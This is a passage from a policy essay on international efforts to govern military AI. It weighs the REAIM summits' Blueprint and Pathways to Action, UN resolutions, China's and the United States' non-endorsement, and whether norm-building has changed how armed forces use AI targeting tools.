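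Bessent also referred to other safeguards, but AsiaOne's Reuters report does not specify them. The report relies on his account alone and cites no agreed text or Chinese statement. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Until they publish something, it is safer to treat the Shenzhen understanding as a sign of what both leaders are willing to let others say about them than as a rule for their armed forces. Trump and Xi have another chance to clarify it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

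### What China's absence costs

Rosen called the lack of consensus in Seoul "disappointing, if not surprising". She argued that governments had held back even from such undemanding principles. If states can't agree that AI should be "ethical and human centric", they are unlikely to agree soon on how much time an officer needs to check a target.

But she warned against mistaking the lack of consensus for a lack of concern. She reported that, in one of the smaller sessions, Chinese representatives privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. This deserves limited weight, because China risks little by criticising an American ally, and the criticism does not show how the Chinese army would use similar software. Still, Chinese officials were willing to discuss a real case, which the Blueprint does not do.

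The states that did not endorse were not a Chinese-led bloc. According to Hong, India and Israel also attended without endorsing, and neither follows Beijing's lead. Russia was excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine, but it probably would not have endorsed anyway, since it voted against the 2024 UN resolution on military AI.

Brekelmans, the Dutch minister, said the organisers would "never have the whole world on board". He also wrote on X that agreed principles were necessary "to confront countries that break rules". Because China didn't endorse the Blueprint, other governments can't accuse China of going back on it, although they can hold China to the Call to Action, the Lima statement and its own declarations about human control.

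### Whether norms need the leading military powers

Herman doubts that agreements of this kind restrain rivals at all. He thinks countries hold back from building automatic killing systems because they know others could use the same weapons against them. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, has more faith in rules but wants the strongest countries to write them. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Zhou wants China and the United States to lead rather than wait for Europe to act. At the same event in Beijing, Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested that Washington and Beijing take up a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define.

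The argument for starting with the great powers is strongest where restraint puts a country at a disadvantage unless its rival shows it too. Suppose a country requires an officer to check every AI-generated missile warning against a second source, which takes several minutes. If its main adversary responds automatically, its generals will press to drop the check, and endorsements from third countries would not reassure them, however many there were. For rules like this, a vague understanding between Xi and an American president may be more useful than a detailed text that China has not endorsed.

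Mennesson and Harjani argue for letting other states go first. The December 2025 resolution on nuclear command passed with 118 votes in favour, none from a nuclear-armed state. They argue that it still created expectations about responsible conduct and put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for 2026. They see the opposition of four of the five recognised nuclear powers as a sign that even non-binding texts can create expectations these governments would rather avoid. The argument is clever but not conclusive, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they objected to the text for ignoring AI's potential benefits, and none of the 118 states that supported it has a nuclear command system to change.

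Smaller powers have a better case for acting without China on conventional forces. Whatever China does, an army gains from testing its software, training its officers and reviewing new systems for legality, because untested software can kill its own soldiers. Several states that endorsed the Blueprint, including South Korea and Ukraine, are serious users or producers of military AI. If they adopted common standards, companies selling to them would have to meet those standards, and later entrants might find it easier to accept them than to invent their own. China's absence therefore weakens the Blueprint's middle part, on putting responsible use into practice, less than its opening part, on international stability.

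This strategy needs middle powers to join, and many had not. In Southeast Asia, where China's choices matter a great deal, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025, Harjani noted in an earlier RSIS commentary. Singapore had held a regional consultation before the summit, and Harjani thought its first challenge would be to persuade more of its neighbours.

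## The case for gradual norm-building and what followed

Few of the Blueprint's defenders called it strong. They valued it as a step in norm-building, which means gradually getting states to accept shared standards in the hope that these will shape behaviour or later become law. If they are right, support should have widened after Seoul, later texts should be more detailed, and some governments should have changed how their armed forces use AI.

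### The argument for going slowly

Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads the security and technology programme at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), made the main argument for patience in Rosen's Carnegie Council article. He called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warned that if diplomats go "too fast, too soon", many countries may not want to engage. A government can avoid working out a position by staying away, but if it keeps attending, it has to send officials, who learn the subject and ask their defence ministry what it is doing. That government may be easier to persuade of something firmer later. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, saw this kind of progression from the first summit to the second.

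Denise Garcia, a political scientist and a member of the Global Commission, held a similar view. Northeastern University's *World leaders want to rein in military AI applications*, an article based on an interview with her, describes REAIM's goal as building "like-mindedness" first among a small group of nations and eventually among all UN members. Garcia played "a very active role" in shaping the draft Blueprint, so she is not a neutral judge of it. But she does not see REAIM as a substitute for law. She said she wanted to debunk ideas, often repeated by diplomats in Geneva, that delay a new treaty.

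Three academics, Assaad, Sanders and Liivoja, called the Blueprint "an important, if modest, development" in The Conversation's *Global powers are grappling with 'responsible' use of military AI* (2024). They slightly overstated its contents by listing "universal legal reviews" among its tangible steps, since the states only encouraged the development of review procedures. They also suggested learning from nuclear non-proliferation, the repair of the ozone layer, and the demilitarisation of outer space and Antarctica. All of these rest on binding treaties, so they are better precedents for gradual work that might lead to binding rules than for keeping the rules voluntary. The ozone case supports the gradualists best, because states agreed on a framework convention with few firm duties in 1985 and then, two years later, on the Montreal Protocol, which limited specific chemicals.

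Alexi Drew of the ICRC complained that companies were selling these systems while experts planned on a timescale of years. That criticism also applies to treaty negotiations, which are often slower, but it weakens the assumption that norm-builders have time to wait. Armies keep equipment for a long time, so any standard adopted after they buy a system has to accommodate it or force it out of service.

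### Harjani's criticism and his remedies

Manoj Harjani wants norm-building to work, and in his January 2025 RSIS commentary he called the Blueprint an important step forward. But he criticized its lack of implementation guidance, funding, and an institution through which countries could commit resources. Without resource commitments, he wrote, the Blueprint "cannot advance military AI governance".

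Harjani proposed that the five co-hosts of the Seoul summit each lead a working group on one issue, which would spread the cost and work of coordination. States that had endorsed the Blueprint would pay to expand the mandate of the Global Commission of experts so that it could support the groups. He also wanted to consider making the regional consultations permanent. Before the summit, organisers had held these in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online for Europe and North America. He liked them because smaller and poorer countries had a voice there, and he thought governments might pay for regional work more readily than for a global body over which they have less influence.

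For example, a country with no lawyers trained to assess targeting software gains little from being encouraged to develop a procedure for legal reviews. Under Harjani's scheme, a working group could draft a model procedure, the Commission's experts could explain how to apply it to software, and a regional body could train the lawyers.

The consultations did continue for a time. In May 2025, South Korea, Spain and the Netherlands brought together around 40 officials from 12 countries to compare national policies, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025). The Global Commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, which fulfilled the expectation that Cho had expressed in his closing speech. Harjani and his colleague Mei Ching Liu summarise the report's five core recommendations in RSIS's *The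 Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026):

- Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law.
- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.
- Conclude a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
- Establish a permanent mechanism for dialogue.
- Create a central network of experts to help countries build knowledge and skills.

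The last two resemble what Harjani had asked for. The nuclear recommendation is more surprising, because the expert body created by the gradualists' own process concluded that voluntary norms were not enough for the decision to use nuclear weapons. Campaigners could fairly cite it, although it covers a much narrower subject than the treaty they want.

### Wider support at the United Nations

The best evidence for Garcia's account comes from the UN General Assembly. It began to consider military AI only in 2024, after discussions in several groups outside the UN, according to the UN disarmament office's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Netherlands and South Korea then brought REAIM's ideas to the Assembly, which adopted their first resolution, 79/239, on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in the military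 domain and its implications for international peace*, 2024). It adopted the second, 80/58, in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that a third resolution passed the disarmament committee on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. The first two had received 165 and 166 votes in the committee, so support was already very high and has grown slightly.

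Some of the Blueprint's language also carried over to the United Nations. In paragraph 3, the endorsing states recognised risks of "an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and lowering threshold of conflict". The United Nations summary of the 2024 resolution lists the same four risks in nearly the same words. In September, 61 states accepted this language, and by November it had the support of 165, including China.

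States could support these resolutions without accepting any limit on their own forces, however. Resolution 79/239 requested a report from the Secretary-General on states' views, and resolution 80/58 provided for a three-day meeting to discuss it. The United States, the most important supporter, nevertheless changed its vote from yes in 2024 to no in 2025, even as the number of supporters grew. Klare reported that its delegation objected to "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime".

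The meeting took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. The discussion was more concrete than the Blueprint because speakers dealt with systems in use, including the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier in the year. According to the Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch legal research centre, there was growing recognition that decision-support systems need dedicated attention. Campaigners had complained in 2024 that states were avoiding this subject.

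Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, but agreed on none. Russia adamantly opposed binding measures. Most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and many favoured a formal working group, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept a consensus-based dialogue, which would give it a veto, and called REAIM a "destructive" attempt by a narrow group to impose ready-made solutions.

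Many states first wanted to see the outcome of the Geneva weapons talks in November, which ended with an agreement to hold more talks, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The October resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The name suggests something more regular than a single meeting, but perhaps less than the working group many had requested.

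In June 2026, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which is close to the institution Harjani found missing, though it is outside REAIM. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia, had helped to fund the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre is also drafting voluntary guidelines for the companies that design these systems, which is at least a belated response to Drew.

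### The fall in support at A Coruña

The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026, went much worse for the gradualists. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, on the closing day, but the United States and China did not, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Harjani and Liu counted 40 endorsements by 26 February. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45, still not including the United States or China.

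By the last day in Seoul, 61 of 96 countries, or 64 per cent, had endorsed the Blueprint. By the last day in A Coruña, 41 per cent of the 85 countries attending had endorsed that summit's document. Later endorsements raise the A Coruña figure to 47 and then 53 per cent, but these are not really shares of the attendance, because a country can endorse the document without having gone to Spain. The closing-day figures are also the fairer comparison because the Seoul total leaves out any country that joined afterwards. If fewer than 96 governments were present in Seoul, the true share there was higher than 64 per cent and the fall was steeper.

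The group's membership matters as much as its size. At least 28 of the 45 countries on Spain's list are European, four are African, and three are Latin American. Brunei endorsed the Blueprint but is not on the list. If the circle of like-minded states were widening, the list should be less European. Kenya is on the list and will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027, which may help broaden the group.

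### How the text changed

REAIM's 28-paragraph Pathways to Action describes itself as building on the Blueprint and says that the time has come for "operationalization", or putting the principles into practice. Compared with the Seoul text, which is reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), it makes real progress on some subjects and goes backwards on others.

| Subject | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
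|---|---|---|
| Testing | Further discussion of measures such as testing protocols (paragraph 10) | Testing requirements in policy, doctrine and procurement (paragraph 15) |
| Risk assessment | A line in the preamble | Consider assessments before deployment, with regular updates (paragraph 14) |
| Legal reviews | Encourage the development of procedures (paragraph 11) | Conduct reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare (paragraph 16) |
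| Records | Personnel should be able to trace outputs (paragraph 9) | Audit trails and incident reporting (paragraph 18) |
| Responsible official | No mention | Encourage a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer (paragraph 21) |
| Decision-support systems | One of five uses that deserve attention (paragraph 4) | They should "support, not replace" human judgement (paragraph 12) |
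| Force | Measures relating to human judgement and control over the use of force (paragraph 9) | No mention of human control or the use of force |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control "especially crucial" (paragraph 5) | No mention |

The newer document would somewhat change the position of the officer with thirty seconds to approve a strike. Paragraph 12 lists training and fatigue among the factors that determine how much human involvement is appropriate. Under paragraph 18, the army would keep records that let an investigator see how quickly the officer approved each name. Paragraph 15 links each system to the uses the army has tested it for, so software tested for finding vehicles should not end up scoring people. A defence official could turn most of these ideas into an order without much redrafting.

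The recommendations, which begin at paragraph 8, are still only invitations, though, because they follow a sentence inviting "all stakeholders, as applicable" to act on them. The Blueprint opened its list in much the same way, but it used the word "commit" three times, and the newer text does not use it at all. The newer provision on legal reviews has a stronger verb but a narrower scope. It applies only to weapons, means and methods of warfare, so a ministry could more easily argue that its targeting software is not covered.

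The missing nuclear paragraph is the largest step back. Harjani and Liu find the omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains why the Global Commission's proposal for a binding agreement made no progress, but not why a non-binding sentence disappeared, since four nuclear-armed states had accepted one in Seoul. If the drafters removed it to attract nuclear powers, they gained no visible new support. Of those four, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan endorsed the new text and the United States did not. The Blueprint's paragraph 5 still stands for the states that endorsed it, but the norm is not growing stronger when its supporters stop repeating it after 17 months.

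### Why fewer states endorsed

American policy is the most obvious explanation for the fall of 26 in closing-day endorsements, though the American refusal to endorse directly accounts for only one of them. Under Trump, the United States voted against the UN resolution, stayed away from the Geneva meeting and suspended work on its own political declaration on military AI, even though that declaration had won many supporters. Dawn's Reuters report gives no official American reason for the refusal in A Coruña. The American complaint about global governance does not explain the refusal well, since REAIM is voluntary and stands outside the UN. Just Security observes that Washington has not rejected REAIM as firmly as it has rejected a UN role.

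Strain between the United States and Europe could account for more of them. Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about the relationship made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Harjani and Liu mention concern at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. The absence of Poland and the three Baltic states from Spain's list fits this explanation, since they rely heavily on American protection. But Finland, Romania and Denmark are on the list, and Greenland is part of the Danish kingdom.

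Harjani and Liu also blame lost momentum, after the organisers postponed the summit from 11–12 September 2025 to February. Five months do not seem long enough for a government to lose interest in a subject it cared about, so the delay probably did more harm because the summit then took place during a transatlantic crisis and after the American vote against the UN resolution.

Harjani and Liu call some observers' view of the UN as a rival platform misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions and meant them to complement the summits. Their argument is convincing about what the sponsors intended but less so about how other governments reacted. A foreign ministry with two people working on disarmament may reasonably decide that one forum on military AI is enough, and choose the one where it has a vote. Just Security warns of "process fatigue" after a run of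 UN working groups on other technologies. However, a country that merely preferred the UN could still have endorsed a non-binding text after travelling to Spain to discuss it.

Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Brekelmans described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", unwilling to limit themselves while their adversaries might not. If this reluctance was a major cause of the fall, Persi Paoli was right that asking for more drives countries away, but three years of summits had also not made those countries readier to accept more, which was the aim of the gradual approach. Nobody has published a survey of the states that held back, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to the text and how much to the politics of that month.

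### Whether any armed force changed its practice

Norm-building ultimately has to change what armies do, and there is little evidence that it has. Neither Harjani and Liu's assessment of the three summits nor Just Security's survey of the talks names a government that changed a rule, a procedure or a weapon because of the Blueprint. Examples may still exist, because both pieces are mainly about diplomacy and defence ministries keep many of their procedures secret. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, found that many international conversations on the subject were still "exploratory" in 2025. Participants were agreeing on terms and identifying concerns more than devising ways to address them.

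Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to the Seoul summit. Assaad, Sanders and Liivoja wrote that governments had begun setting up risk-mitigation processes and toolkits in the 18 months before the summit, and the US Department of Defense had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. A government with such policies could endorse the Blueprint as a description of what it already did. Stronger evidence of the summit's influence would be a military directive that cites the Blueprint, or a new review procedure in a country that had none before September 2024.

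The conduct of two prominent endorsers is not encouraging. The United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul summit, but *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, October 2026) reported that its new government had strengthened its commitment to its AI ambitions. The paper's call for guardrails does not prove that British forces lack them, but it suggests that co-hosting had not settled the question. The United States declined to endorse the A Coruña text in February 2026 and used Maven to help identify targets in Iran between that month and April. The Blueprint does not forbid such use. Paragraph 9(f) recommends that officers understand the software's suggestions, but outsiders have no report showing whether American officers did, because the states in Seoul did not agree to write any.
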